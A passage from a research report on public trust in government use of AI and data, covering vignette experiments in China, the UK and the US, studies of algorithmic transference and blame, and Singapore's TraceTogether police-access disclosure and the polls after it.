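Participants in these experiments were younger, more urban or better educated than the Chinese population, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Guo and Kostka found the strongest reactions among people in their late twenties to mid-thirties, the better educated and those who follow foreign news, which would make the national effect smaller than the one they measured. But Xu, Kostka and Cao found stronger reactions among students who relied on state media, which would make the national effect larger.

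Fear probably reduces the measured effects. Guo and Kostka argue that because they asked directly, some respondents would have hidden how much the stories had worried them. But people may forget a story soon after reading it, and none of these experiments measured opinions weeks later. In an older experiment that Guo and Kostka cite, researchers gave university students in Beijing up to 18 months of free access to tools for getting round internet censorship. Students who used the tools to read uncensored news came to think worse of the government's performance. Because they had months of news rather than a single paragraph, the experiment does not show how long a paragraph's effect would last.

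Outside an experiment, people also hear the government's reply and learn what others think. In an online experiment in China described in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, videos criticising a law increased the share of people willing to send the government negative feedback by 6.6 percentage points. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced it by 4.8 points. When people were told how negatively others viewed the law's critics, the effect of the videos disappeared. People who learn something unwelcome about a government system may therefore keep quiet if they expect others to disapprove of them.

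### Surveillance that people barely notice

Xu earlier studied why people object less to digital surveillance than to informers. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* argues that people react to signs that another person is watching, and that computers give off few such signs. Informers also betray friends and may invent accusations for personal gain.

To test this, Xu gave 539 students at two Chinese universities a paper questionnaire in March 2019. It described a university that moved students from a new dormitory to a worse one without refunding the difference in rent. The students were considering a complaint to the Ministry of Education. Some respondents read that the university used student informers to find out who was involved, some that it monitored students online, and some that it did not know who had taken part.

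Informers lowered trust in fellow students by 23%, and online monitoring lowered it by 10%. Informers also lowered approval of how the university handled student affairs by 26%, while online monitoring had no clear effect. Xu uses that approval to measure legitimacy, but it better fits the narrower idea of satisfaction with an authority's performance. A university is also not a government, although most Chinese universities are state bodies that sometimes help suppress activism.

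Online monitoring also made students less willing to join the complaint themselves, by 0.28 on a four-point scale. Informers had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in Xu's main analysis, probably because students would have filed the complaint online, where informers could not see them. On average, respondents expected 44% of students in the building to take part. Informers lowered that expectation by 18 percentage points and online monitoring by 16, a difference that could be due to chance. Digital surveillance therefore discouraged people from complaining at least as much as informers did, without making them noticeably less satisfied with the authorities. A government could mistake the resulting low number of complaints and steady approval ratings for consent.

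Xu then looked for the same pattern outside the experiment. On 12 August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Posts about the disaster spread quickly, and censorship on the social network Weibo rose about tenfold. A national survey of 10,968 people was under way that summer, so Xu compared internet users interviewed shortly before the explosions with others in the same provinces interviewed shortly after.

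After the Tianjin explosions, people were less likely to think the law protected their right to criticise the government and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. Their trust in other people did not clearly change, which matches the experiment. But approval of the government was lower in the one and two weeks after the explosions than in the same length of time before, and Xu attributes this to the disaster itself. The explosions were an industrial accident that did not involve AI, but they show that a visible failure can lower the support Chinese people report to an interviewer. If fear alone determined their answers, the heavier censorship should have kept that support steady or raised it.

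Approval fell less in provinces where the police had built camera networks in more counties. Xu argues that stronger surveillance and censorship kept news of the accident from spreading. Provinces with many cameras may differ in other ways, such as wealth, so the comparison cannot establish this. If he is right, approval fell less in those provinces partly because fewer people knew about the accident.

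## Experiments on government AI that works and government AI that fails

After a disaster like the one in Tianjin, people react to the accident, the news coverage and the censorship at once, so it is hard to tell which changed their opinion of the government. Vignette experiments like Guo and Kostka's avoid this problem because randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short scenario and then answer the same questions. If one group reads that a benefits office's software works well and another reads that it makes mistakes, any large difference in their trust should come from the text.

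### How benefits and drawbacks change trust

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat government AI as a case of delegation. A person who hires a lawyer gives up some control over the case and may be unable to judge the lawyer's work. Voters similarly hand tasks to officials, who may hand them on to software. The researchers thought people could lose control at that point if the state could no longer manage without the software, if nobody could see how it reached its decisions, or if people had no effective way to challenge them.

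To test how people react to these drawbacks, they recruited 1,201 people in the UK through an online panel and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three scenarios in random order, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail, and saw one of five versions of each, chosen at random.

In the first version of the welfare scenario, officials check every document by hand, often take four to six weeks and sometimes make mistakes. In the second, an AI system checks the documents in minutes, often approves simple cases within 24 hours, catches more fraud and saves money. The other three versions describe the same benefits and add a drawback. In the dependence version, the agency has dismissed so many officials that the remaining staff cannot work out why the system makes errors with self-employed applicants. In the appeals version, officials approve most of the AI's decisions without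 a proper check, and the AI also handles the first appeal. In the opacity version, the developer refuses to reveal how the system works, and critics suspect that it disadvantages groups such as single parents.

After each scenario, people rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two measured trust, such as whether people can trust the government to make quick and good decisions. The other two measured a sense of lost control, such as whether anonymous forces make the decisions that affect a person's life.

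| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control | Change in trust: tax | Change in trust: welfare | Change in trust: bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 | | | |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 | +0.41 | +0.67 | +0.38 |
| Benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 | -0.55 | -0.24 | -0.57 |
| Benefits and weak appeals | 2.76 | 5.36 | -0.57 | -0.20 | -0.41 |
| Benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 | -0.65 | -0.40 | -0.51 |

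The changes in the last three columns compare each AI version with human officials. Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, but adding any one drawback lowered it by about a full point, to well below its level under human officials. The benefits alone also made people feel less in control. The share of people who felt a loss of control (scored above the middle of the scale) was 45.4% in the human version and 81.6% in the dependence version.

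The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the same amount. In the human version, 45.4% wanted more, compared with 23% in the benefits version. (The paper gives the same 45.4% figure for loss of control, which may be a coincidence.) In the versions with drawbacks, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less. People were presumably comparing against the scenario they had just read, in which AI processed every case, so those who wanted less AI did not necessarily want none.

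Welfare was an exception. The benefits raised trust most there, perhaps because a wait of several weeks hurts more when a family needs the money for food. Adding dependence or weak appeals cancelled that gain, but the remaining falls of 0.24 and 0.20 could be due to chance. People may therefore tolerate more from a system that solves an urgent problem, as a government that relies on results would hope.

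The experiment does not show that people mind these drawbacks more in AI than in human officials, because no group read about officials who kept their reasons secret or ignored appeals. Such officials would presumably lower trust too. Some of the wording was also harsh, and one tax version ended by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". It is also unclear which government people had in mind, because the researchers asked them to imagine that their country worked as described and then asked about trust in the government "in this country". Many probably answered for the imagined country, since trust in the real British government is unlikely to rise by half a point in a few minutes.

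### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues expect the benefits of government AI to reach the public before the drawbacks, and they call the result "failure by success". At first, people notice that refunds arrive sooner, and their trust rises. The government then extends AI to more services and lets experienced staff go. As more people deal with the systems, more find that nobody can explain or correct a decision, and by then the government has too few trained officials to return to the old way.

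Success also weakens a government in Huntington's performance dilemma, but it does so because people come to take good results for granted. In failure by success, people may still value fast refunds, but the rapid spread of the system that provides them exposes more people to its drawbacks. Both could happen to the same government if residents stopped giving it credit for a two-day refund but still resented having nobody to complain to.

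The experiment's figures give a rough idea of how long the gain in trust might last. If everyone who knows only about the benefits trusts the government half a point more than under human officials, and everyone who has also heard about dependence trusts it half a point less, average trust stays above its starting level until half the population has heard about dependence. With each scenario's own figures, the limit is about 43% of the population for tax and 74% for welfare. A government that can keep the drawbacks out of the news can therefore keep the gain for longer, as the information experiments in China also suggest.

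This calculation assumes that people's reactions to reading a paragraph last, but nobody in the experiment lived with an AI system for years. People might get used to opaque software, as most have got used to not knowing how a bank decides on loans. The experiment supports one step in the argument, that people who learn of the drawbacks trust the government less, but it does not show that wider use leads people to learn of them.

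### When one system's failure counts against others

A government with many AI systems also needs to know whether one system's failure changes what people expect of the others. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 preregistered studies of 3,724 people in the United States. (Preregistered means the researchers published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to change the analysis to suit the results.) People generalised from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people, an effect the researchers called algorithmic transference.

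In one study, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then recalculated her needs and cut the hours to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, as in the original article, and half read that a person had. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, and the second group rated how likely a Kentucky state employee was to do so.

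The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The effect is modest, but it was similar in a sample matched to the American population and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Other studies measured how failures affected people's willingness to use services and their trust in an agency.

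| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of errors in another state's disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Likelihood of errors in Social Security, national sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Likelihood of errors in fraud checks, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Reluctance to apply for family assistance, parents | 3.97 | 2.93 |
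| Reluctance to use a consumer protection service | 4.36 | 3.56 |
| Trust in another state's police department | 2.52 | 4.02 |

In the studies of reluctance and trust, people read about a failure and then rated a service that used the same kind of decision-maker. Parents who had read about a faulty algorithm, for example, were about one point less willing to apply for family assistance if an algorithm would calculate it. The researchers estimated that expecting further errors explained only about a quarter to a third of these differences. Much of the rest may be a dislike of letting algorithms handle benefits or child protection, which people might have expressed without reading about a failure.

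Every group read about a failure, so the studies do not show how much a failure lowers people's expectations. Some of the gap might exist before they read about it, if people already think that algorithms make more mistakes than officials. To reduce this problem, Longoni and colleagues told everyone in one study that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average. The gap remained, at 5.44 for the algorithm against 4.77 for the person. The researchers call the failing software AI, but at least some of the real cases involved simpler software. Universal Credit, the British benefit behind one of the articles, is calculated by a fixed formula.

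The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike. Someone who meets a rude clerk doesn't conclude that all clerks are rude, because clerks obviously differ. In one study, 502 participants rated the algorithms that do such work in various states as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than the people who do it (4.46). This perceived similarity accounted statistically for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms made no difference.

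Two changes to the scenario removed the effect. In one study, some participants also read that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. They rated their expectation of errors by another algorithm at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who had not read this, and their rating was no longer clearly higher than the rating for a person. In another study, participants read that an algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan and that Ohio would use one only to assist a human official, who would make the final decision. They rated the likelihood of errors at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person deciding alone.

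Governments could use both of these findings to reassure the public, but the reassurance might be false. The UAE is building a shared platform on which its ministries can create AI agents, so its systems may share faults, and telling residents otherwise would mislead them. Human oversight can also be mainly a formality. In the appeals versions of the British tax and welfare scenarios, officials formally approved every decision but had no time to check them. Trust was clearly lower than under human officials in the tax scenario, though not in the welfare one. Promising a human decision-maker may therefore win acceptance at first but damage trust if people discover that the human approves decisions without checking them.

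Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found algorithmic transference in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In each of their four experiments, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The researchers work at Shanghai International Studies University but recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel used mainly in Western countries, so the results are probably weak evidence of Chinese opinion. They studied AI that serves consumers rather than AI used by governments.

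Dai and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If people think all algorithms are alike, a ministry should explain how its system differs from the one that failed. If people think algorithms cannot learn, the ministry should show that it has corrected the fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied much less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, unless it could learn. Systems built on recent AI might therefore regain people's trust after a failure more easily than older software, but only if people believe they improve.

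### Who uses the AI, and for what

Acceptance also depends on who runs the system. In the winter of 2021–22, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, showed 4,198 Americans a scenario in which either the local sheriff's office or the FBI used AI. The AI either predicted where crime would occur or searched for misconduct by officers. Some participants also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

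People trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool or share personal data with it. Average support was a little below neutral for both agencies, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by 0.64, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so some of the apparent trust in local government may be trust in the Republican Party.

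Overall support did not clearly differ between AI that watched the public and AI that watched the police. Democrats supported both uses more than Republicans did, but they leaned towards checking the police, while Republicans leaned towards predicting crime. Support was just as high when the agency admitted that it lacked the expertise to use the tool fully. If this is typical, the public does little to stop a government from introducing AI before the government is ready to use it, and reacts only once something has gone wrong.

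The preference for local agencies may not apply in China. In the 2018 survey by Nicholson and Huang, more people trusted the central government than their city or county government, even when a list experiment hid their answers. Chinese respondents might therefore prefer a national AI system to a local one.

Support also depends on how complex the task is. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024 and analysed 987 and 2,157 complete responses respectively. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI that does routine administrative work was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For AI that does complex work, it was 2.23 and 2.75. The researchers describe people as relatively open to AI in routine work, but even there the British average was below the midpoint of 3. The question asked about uses of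 AI "in politics", which may have lowered support.

The Japanese were more favourable than the British to AI in administration, although few of them had told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate it. People can apparently accept software in a government office while doubting that ministers can control the technology industry. In both countries, people who trusted the government were more supportive, but belief in AI's benefits was more strongly linked to support. After accounting for both, each extra point of belief in the benefits, on a seven-point scale, went with about a third of a point more support for AI in routine work, while an extra point of trust in government went with about a twentieth. This fits the idea that people accept government AI for its results, although people who already support it may see more benefits. Pickering and colleagues did not run an experiment,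 so they cannot tell which came first.

Personal experience of algorithms seems to affect support for their use in government less than one might expect. In February 2023, researchers began a field experiment on an American online labour platform, and about 1,500 workers completed it. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a member of staff had. Some workers got the better-paid task they preferred and others did not. Workers in the algorithm group were less satisfied and put in less effort. But several days later, their support for government use of algorithms in decisions such as parole and food assistance had not changed, whether or not they had got the task they preferred.

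As part of their tasks, some workers also read expert comments about AI, while others read expert comments about fashion. Reading mostly positive comments about AI made people slightly more favourable to its use in public policy, and the change was still measurable four to seven days later. People therefore seem to learn more about government AI from what they read than from being subject to an algorithm's decisions. This can be reconciled with algorithmic transference, because a worker who misses out on a better-paid task does not know whether the algorithm made a mistake, whereas the news articles in the transference studies made the mistake clear.

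### Who gets the blame when an algorithm errs

Officials might use an algorithm partly to avoid blame. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a risk-scoring algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases, possibly because they expected to be blamed less if the defendant offended again. Judges might also fear criticism for ignoring a recommendation that turns out to be right.

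*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested these concerns in two preregistered experiments about judges, with three representative American samples. The experiments found no support for the predicted effects on blame. If the public does not share officials' assumptions about blame, judges who follow a score to protect themselves give up their own judgment without gaining that protection.

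By contrast, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* reports a vignette experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed government authorities less for an administrative error when AI had made it, or helped to make it, than when a human official had. They blamed the authorities more when they also received information about how deserving the victims were. A news report that humanises a wrongly refused applicant might therefore undo some of the protection that the software gives officials.

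The Chinese and American results differ, but not necessarily because of the political system. A judge is a named person with a duty to decide, whereas often nobody is obviously responsible for an administrative error. The Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to blame the authorities, although that would not by itself explain why they blamed them less for AI errors than for human ones. As Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, researchers still know little about how citizens assign responsibility to public bodies for algorithmic failures.

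If the Chinese result holds, a government can defend itself after a failure by blaming the software. When a ministry says that an algorithm wrongly refused a family's housing subsidy, people may forgive the ministry. But because of algorithmic transference, they may also become more suspicious of the algorithms in the tax office and the hospital. That would be a serious problem for a government that has promised to put AI in half its services. If it blames an official instead, people are less likely to expect the same mistake elsewhere, but they may be angrier with the government.

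In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied who had to answer for government AI and who held them to account. Citizens thought it more legitimate for humans than for AI systems to hold others to account. This may help explain why the British participants reacted badly to appeals that an AI would review first, even though such appeals might be quicker.

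### How far the results carry over

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Britain and the United States, but some of it should apply elsewhere. People may think that algorithms are alike whether or not their country holds elections. But in one of the American studies, algorithmic transference was clear only among people who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology. Chinese respondents in international polls are unusually comfortable with AI, so the effect may be weaker in China. It also depends on people hearing about the failure, and the Chinese government can limit coverage.

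The effects on trust are harder to transfer to other countries. The British participants began with low trust, at 3.21 out of 7, so good news had room to raise it. In China, about 90% of people tell pollsters that they trust the central government, so good news can hardly raise the figure, while bad news can lower it a lot. Singapore is in a similar position, with about three-quarters of people trusting the government. But Singaporeans, unlike the Chinese, can vote against the government and take complaints to an MP, which might limit the damage.

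The questions may also mean different things to British and Chinese respondents. A British voter who agrees that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" is comparing the present with a time when voters had more control. A Chinese respondent might agree for reasons unrelated to AI, or might think it too risky to answer honestly, as Guo and Kostka suspected some people in their experiment did.

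Even within Britain and the United States, scenario studies mostly measure first reactions. Half of the participants in the British experiment read three scenarios and answered questions about each in six and a half minutes or less. They had to spend at least 30 seconds on each scenario, which is more attention than many people give to a news story about tax software. They did not hear the government's side, and they had no money at stake. After a real failure, weeks of coverage could do more damage than one paragraph, or an apology and prompt compensation could repair the damage.

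People's stated intentions are also uncertain evidence of what they will do. A parent may tell a researcher that she would hesitate to apply for family assistance if an algorithm made the decision, but apply anyway when the rent is due. A survey a year later might record that she used the system without complaint. To find out whether she had come to trust it, researchers would need to question people like her before a real failure and ask them the same questions long afterwards.

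## Singapore after the TraceTogether disclosure

In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that it had given the public a false assurance about personal data from TraceTogether, the contact-tracing programme. TraceTogether used no AI, and its software worked as intended. The fault lay in what ministers had said about it. Several pollsters were already asking Singaporeans every few weeks how well the government was doing, so researchers can compare opinion before and after a real failure.

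### A promise and a slow start

TraceTogether began as a phone app in March 2020. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan (2020), the minister in charge, explained to Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme* how it worked. The app used Bluetooth to detect nearby phones running it and kept an encrypted list of them on the user's phone, deleting each entry after 25 days. If the user caught Covid-19, the list went to the Ministry of Health, where contact tracers used it to find people to quarantine. "This data is only used for contact tracing," Balakrishnan said. Another minister had given the same assurance in writing the day before.

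In May 2020 the Singapore pollster Blackbox Research found that 45% of respondents had heard of the app but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government to trace their movements, according to RSIS's *Coronavirus* (2020). Some of this resistance rested on a misunderstanding, because the app recorded who had been near whom, not where. In a survey by the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a Singapore think tank, nearly six in ten residents supported using security cameras to monitor people's movements during the lockdown, while just under half would let the authorities track their phones without consent (The Straits Times, 2020). Chinese respondents in Chen and Zhan's experiments also preferred cameras to phone tracking.

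By early June, 1.5 million people had downloaded the app. It worked poorly on iPhones, which Balakrishnan gave as the reason for not making it compulsory. The government would instead develop a small device, later called the token, that did the same job without a phone. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the token within days, and YouGov's *Almost half trust the government with their private data* reported that 43% of respondents were unwilling to carry one.

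In the autumn the government announced that it would require TraceTogether check-ins at shopping centres, restaurants, schools and other public places. It also made 70% uptake a condition for easing social restrictions further. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues) reports that uptake rose from 40% in July to more than 70% in December. By early January it had reached about 78% of residents, or 4.2 million people (Fortune, 2021). Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021) attributes the rise to both the government's assurances and the new rule.

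The rule took effect later than planned. *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that people could still scan a QR code instead in January and February 2021, and that TraceTogether became compulsory at these places only from June. Most people who joined in late 2020 therefore did so because they expected to need TraceTogether soon, and because their neighbours' chances of a normal social life depended on enough people joining.

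### What the minister had missed

On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including data from TraceTogether (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). He was answering Christopher de Souza, an MP from the ruling party, who had asked whether the police would use the data in such investigations. The programme changed its privacy statement the same day.

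The conflict arose because Parliament had not exempted TraceTogether data from section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, so the minister's promise could not stop police from obtaining it. Under that section, police may order people to produce data that officers consider "necessary or desirable" for an investigation, as Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) pointed out that the same power covered bank and phone records, and admitted that he had not thought of the code when he gave the assurance. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the police would restrict themselves to very serious offences, but at that point this was left to their discretion, according to The Online Citizen (2021).

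CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* noted that the police could also obtain records from SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and BluePass, a contact-tracing device for migrant workers. SafeEntry recorded which places people had visited, so its records would probably have given a detective more information than TraceTogether's list of nearby phones.

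The government took a month to explain clearly what the police had done. In early January ministers mentioned a murder case, and Rice Media, a Singapore magazine, understood in *Forget The TraceTogether Data* (2021) that the data had helped to solve it. On 2 February Desmond Tan told Parliament, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder committed in May 2020. The suspect had not installed the app, so the police obtained nothing useful.

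Balakrishnan said that police use had not occurred to him or his engineers. He told Parliament that he had been so taken with the technology that "I got blindsided" (Malay Mail, 2021). This explains his promise, but the police had requested the data before he learned that they could, so somebody in the government knew about the power and did not correct him. The opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, complained that several ministers had given blanket assurances from at least mid-2020, and said that clarity from the start could have avoided the furore.

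The oversight also does not explain the delay after Balakrishnan found out. The Singapore news site Mothership (2021) set out the sequence from his answers in Parliament. At the end of October, a member of the public asked him whether he was sure the code did not apply, even in a murder case. His staff checked and told him it did, and that the police had already made a request. In November he discussed with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. De Souza filed his question in early December and received the answer a month later. Balakrishnan said he would have returned to Parliament to correct the record even without the question.

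People who joined in November and December, when uptake passed 70%, were relying on an assurance that the minister already knew was wrong. The cabinet could still have made it true by exempting the data, but nobody told the public that it was in doubt. Whatever pressure these people were under, they did not know what the system allowed, so they had not consented to it.

### The February 2021 law

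On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law, according to MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Balakrishnan and Shanmugam met journalists, lawyers, technology experts and academics the same day to hear their views. The bill went to Parliament on 1 February under an urgent procedure that allows all stages in one sitting, and it passed that week. In the debate Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the mistake and said he regretted the anxiety it had caused. He compared the mistake to a complication in surgery, after which a doctor should be completely open with the patient.

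MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) describes the legal limits on using personal contact-tracing data. Public bodies could use the data only for contact tracing, except in police investigations into seven categories of serious offence: those involving dangerous weapons, terrorism, killing or life-threatening injury, drug crimes that carry the death penalty, escape from custody where others are in danger, kidnapping, and serious sexual assault. These limits overrode any other law. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both. Once the pandemic was over, the government had to stop collecting the data and delete what it held.

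The law did not restore the original promise. Australia had barred its police from using contact-tracing data, and when Lim and other MPs raised that model, Tan answered that every country is different. Balakrishnan asked MPs whether they would refuse to let police unlock a kidnapped child's token if the parents begged for it. The example is an argument for an exception, but it is also a reason people might have accepted one in June 2020. Balakrishnan said there would have been no debate if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" to his promise.

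Enforcement stayed inside the government. Police requests for data had to come from an officer of at least inspector rank and be approved by the Criminal Investigation Department. One MP suggested an independent channel for complaints about misuse, but Balakrishnan replied that an official under the Government Data Office would investigate such complaints, according to Mothership's account of his closing speech. The Workers' Party, the main opposition party, supported the bill, and its leader, Pritam Singh, urged the public to use TraceTogether. The smaller Progress Singapore Party opposed the bill.

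Later in 2021, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) replied to a report by the UN's expert on privacy and denied that the amendments were "function creep". It argued that they restricted the police and that only Parliament could extend the list of offences. The government also published reports every six months on police requests for the data. The law did narrow police powers, but people had joined on the understanding that the police had no access at all. Compared with that promise, the law gave their data a second purpose. This is an unusual case of function creep because, as far as Parliament heard, the police had asked for the data once and gained nothing from it.

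### Uptake and deletion requests

*Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (RSIS, 2021) reported that some users were limiting their use of TraceTogether, and a political scientist predicted that the issue would affect uptake. But enrolment kept rising. By 26 February, about 4.7 million people had the app or a token, according to *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether* (The Nation Thailand, 2021). Balakrishnan told Parliament that the number had reached 4.92 million by the end of April, about 92% of the population over the age of six (*TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, 2021).

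Very few people left TraceTogether after the disclosure. In the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and more than 390,000 joined. Balakrishnan inferred that Singaporeans knew he had misspoken but trusted the system and the police, according to Mothership. His successor, Josephine Teo, later said that about 5,900 users had left between January 2021 and April 2022, or some 370 a month (*Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*, 2022). Departures in the month after the disclosure were therefore no higher than average.

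Neither figure is good evidence of trust. Many of the 390,000 probably joined because they expected to need TraceTogether to enter a shopping centre. Users who objected also had little need to deregister, because they could turn off Bluetooth or leave the token in a drawer and still count as enrolled. Balakrishnan acknowledged that people could do this, and asked why they would want to deprive their families of protection.

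### What the polls recorded

Opinion polls give a better comparison than TraceTogether adoption, because people had to use TraceTogether to enter restaurants. Blackbox Research publishes a monthly index of satisfaction with the government. Its *YKA December* (2020) and *YKA March 2021* (2021) report the index before and after the disclosure, along with satisfaction on particular issues. A YouGov tracker asked whether the government was handling Covid-19 well.

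| Share satisfied or positive | December 2020 | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbox Research: overall satisfaction index | 85% | 84% (March 2021) |
| Blackbox Research: government accountability | 86% | 84% (March 2021) |
| Blackbox Research: civil rights, liberties and free speech | 82% | 79% (March 2021) |
| Blackbox Research: cost of living | 68% | 64% (March 2021) |
| YouGov: government is handling Covid-19 well | 88% | 90% (April 2021) |

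The overall index fell two points in January and had recovered one by February. Satisfaction with accountability and civil liberties, the two issues closest to the broken promise, fell slightly more than the overall index. Satisfaction with the cost of living fell further than either, after a budget that raised petrol duty. All these changes are small enough to be due to chance. People had noticed the disclosure, since TraceTogether data was among the news stories that respondents to Blackbox's February survey followed most.

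A rise in infections hurt public satisfaction far more than the disclosure did. Satisfaction with the government's handling of Covid-19 fell from 82% in August 2021 to 59% in early October as daily cases climbed into the thousands, according to Low's (2021) account of the IPS polls. IPS had polled about 500 people at a time since April 2020, and 59% was its lowest result. One poll ran from 6 to 13 January 2021, starting two days after the disclosure, so even at the height of the outcry satisfaction did not fall as low as it did when cases surged. Mathew Mathews, who led the research, said in a report reposted by Toluna (2021), the company whose panel IPS used, that satisfaction was "very much dependent on whether they see certain kinds of goals achieved".

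### Trust in a promise and trust in a state

Satisfaction with Covid policy is what Easton called specific support, and it could stay high even if people no longer trusted what ministers said about data. The best evidence on that narrower kind of trust comes from interviews that Huang and colleagues conducted at their hospital from July 2020 to February 2021. They asked 4,097 patients and visitors about contact tracing, including what worried them about it. A computer scored the answers by adding up the values assigned to positive and negative words. The average score was lowest in January 2021. In January and February, 16% of the phrases people used about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code.

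Uptake in the same survey kept rising, and by mid-February more than 90% of the older respondents and 80% to 90% of the younger ones were using TraceTogether. Huang and colleagues suggest that many had joined involuntarily, because scores had already become more negative after the government announced compulsory check-ins. That would mean acceptance fell while compliance rose. The evidence is weakened by the survey's design and response rate: the researchers interviewed different people each month, about a quarter declined to answer the open questions, and a question about worries will always produce negative answers. Some respondents became more confident in early 2021 that the programme kept data secure, perhaps because ministers were explaining the safeguards every few days.

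In a Blackbox poll in December 2020, before the disclosure, 32% of respondents doubted that the government would use TraceTogether data only for Covid-19, according to Rice Media. Blackbox's satisfaction index stood at 85% that month, so many people must have been satisfied with the government but sceptical of this promise. The disclosure confirmed their suspicion, which is one of the conditions under which function creep should do little further harm to acceptance. Repeating the question in January would have shown how many of the other 68% changed their minds.

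Before the disclosure, many residents had confidence in the state but also worried about their data. In interviews between November 2019 and March 2020, at least 70% of residents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in state institutions, according to The Straits Times (2021). *Gauging the Acceptance of Contact Tracing Technology* (Ong and Loo, 2021) reports another survey from before the pandemic, in which people worried less about the government collecting their data than about businesses doing so, but still worried a fair amount.

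General trust in the government seems to have eased privacy concerns. Kang and colleagues surveyed Singaporeans in January and February 2021 and many of them again in August. People who trusted the government more in the first survey had fewer privacy concerns six months later and saw more benefit in TraceTogether. A 50-year-old teacher told the researchers that she had not wanted the app but downloaded it because "I trust that my government knows what they're doing". Others worried that the government might use the data for something else, and those worries were closely tied to how open they thought the government was about its actions. The first survey began after the disclosure, so the study cannot show how much the disclosure had already reduced trust.

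The rise in Edelman's trust figures since 2019 could hide a permanent loss of a point or two, particularly among younger people. Ethos suggests that younger Singaporeans have not built up the same trust in government as older Singaporeans, who saw the country go from poverty to wealth, and may care more about sound processes and checks on power. If so, a broken promise about data should matter most to younger Singaporeans.

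### The Bizfile exposure

Almost four years later, Singapore had a second data failure that also involved no AI. On 9 December 2024 the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), which keeps the country's company register, launched a new version of its Bizfile portal. Anyone who searched for a person on the register could see that person's full national identity number free of charge. Singaporeans had learned to guard these numbers, partly because data protection rules had stopped most organisations from collecting them without good reason since 2019. People made more than 500,000 searches before ACRA switched the function off on 13 December.

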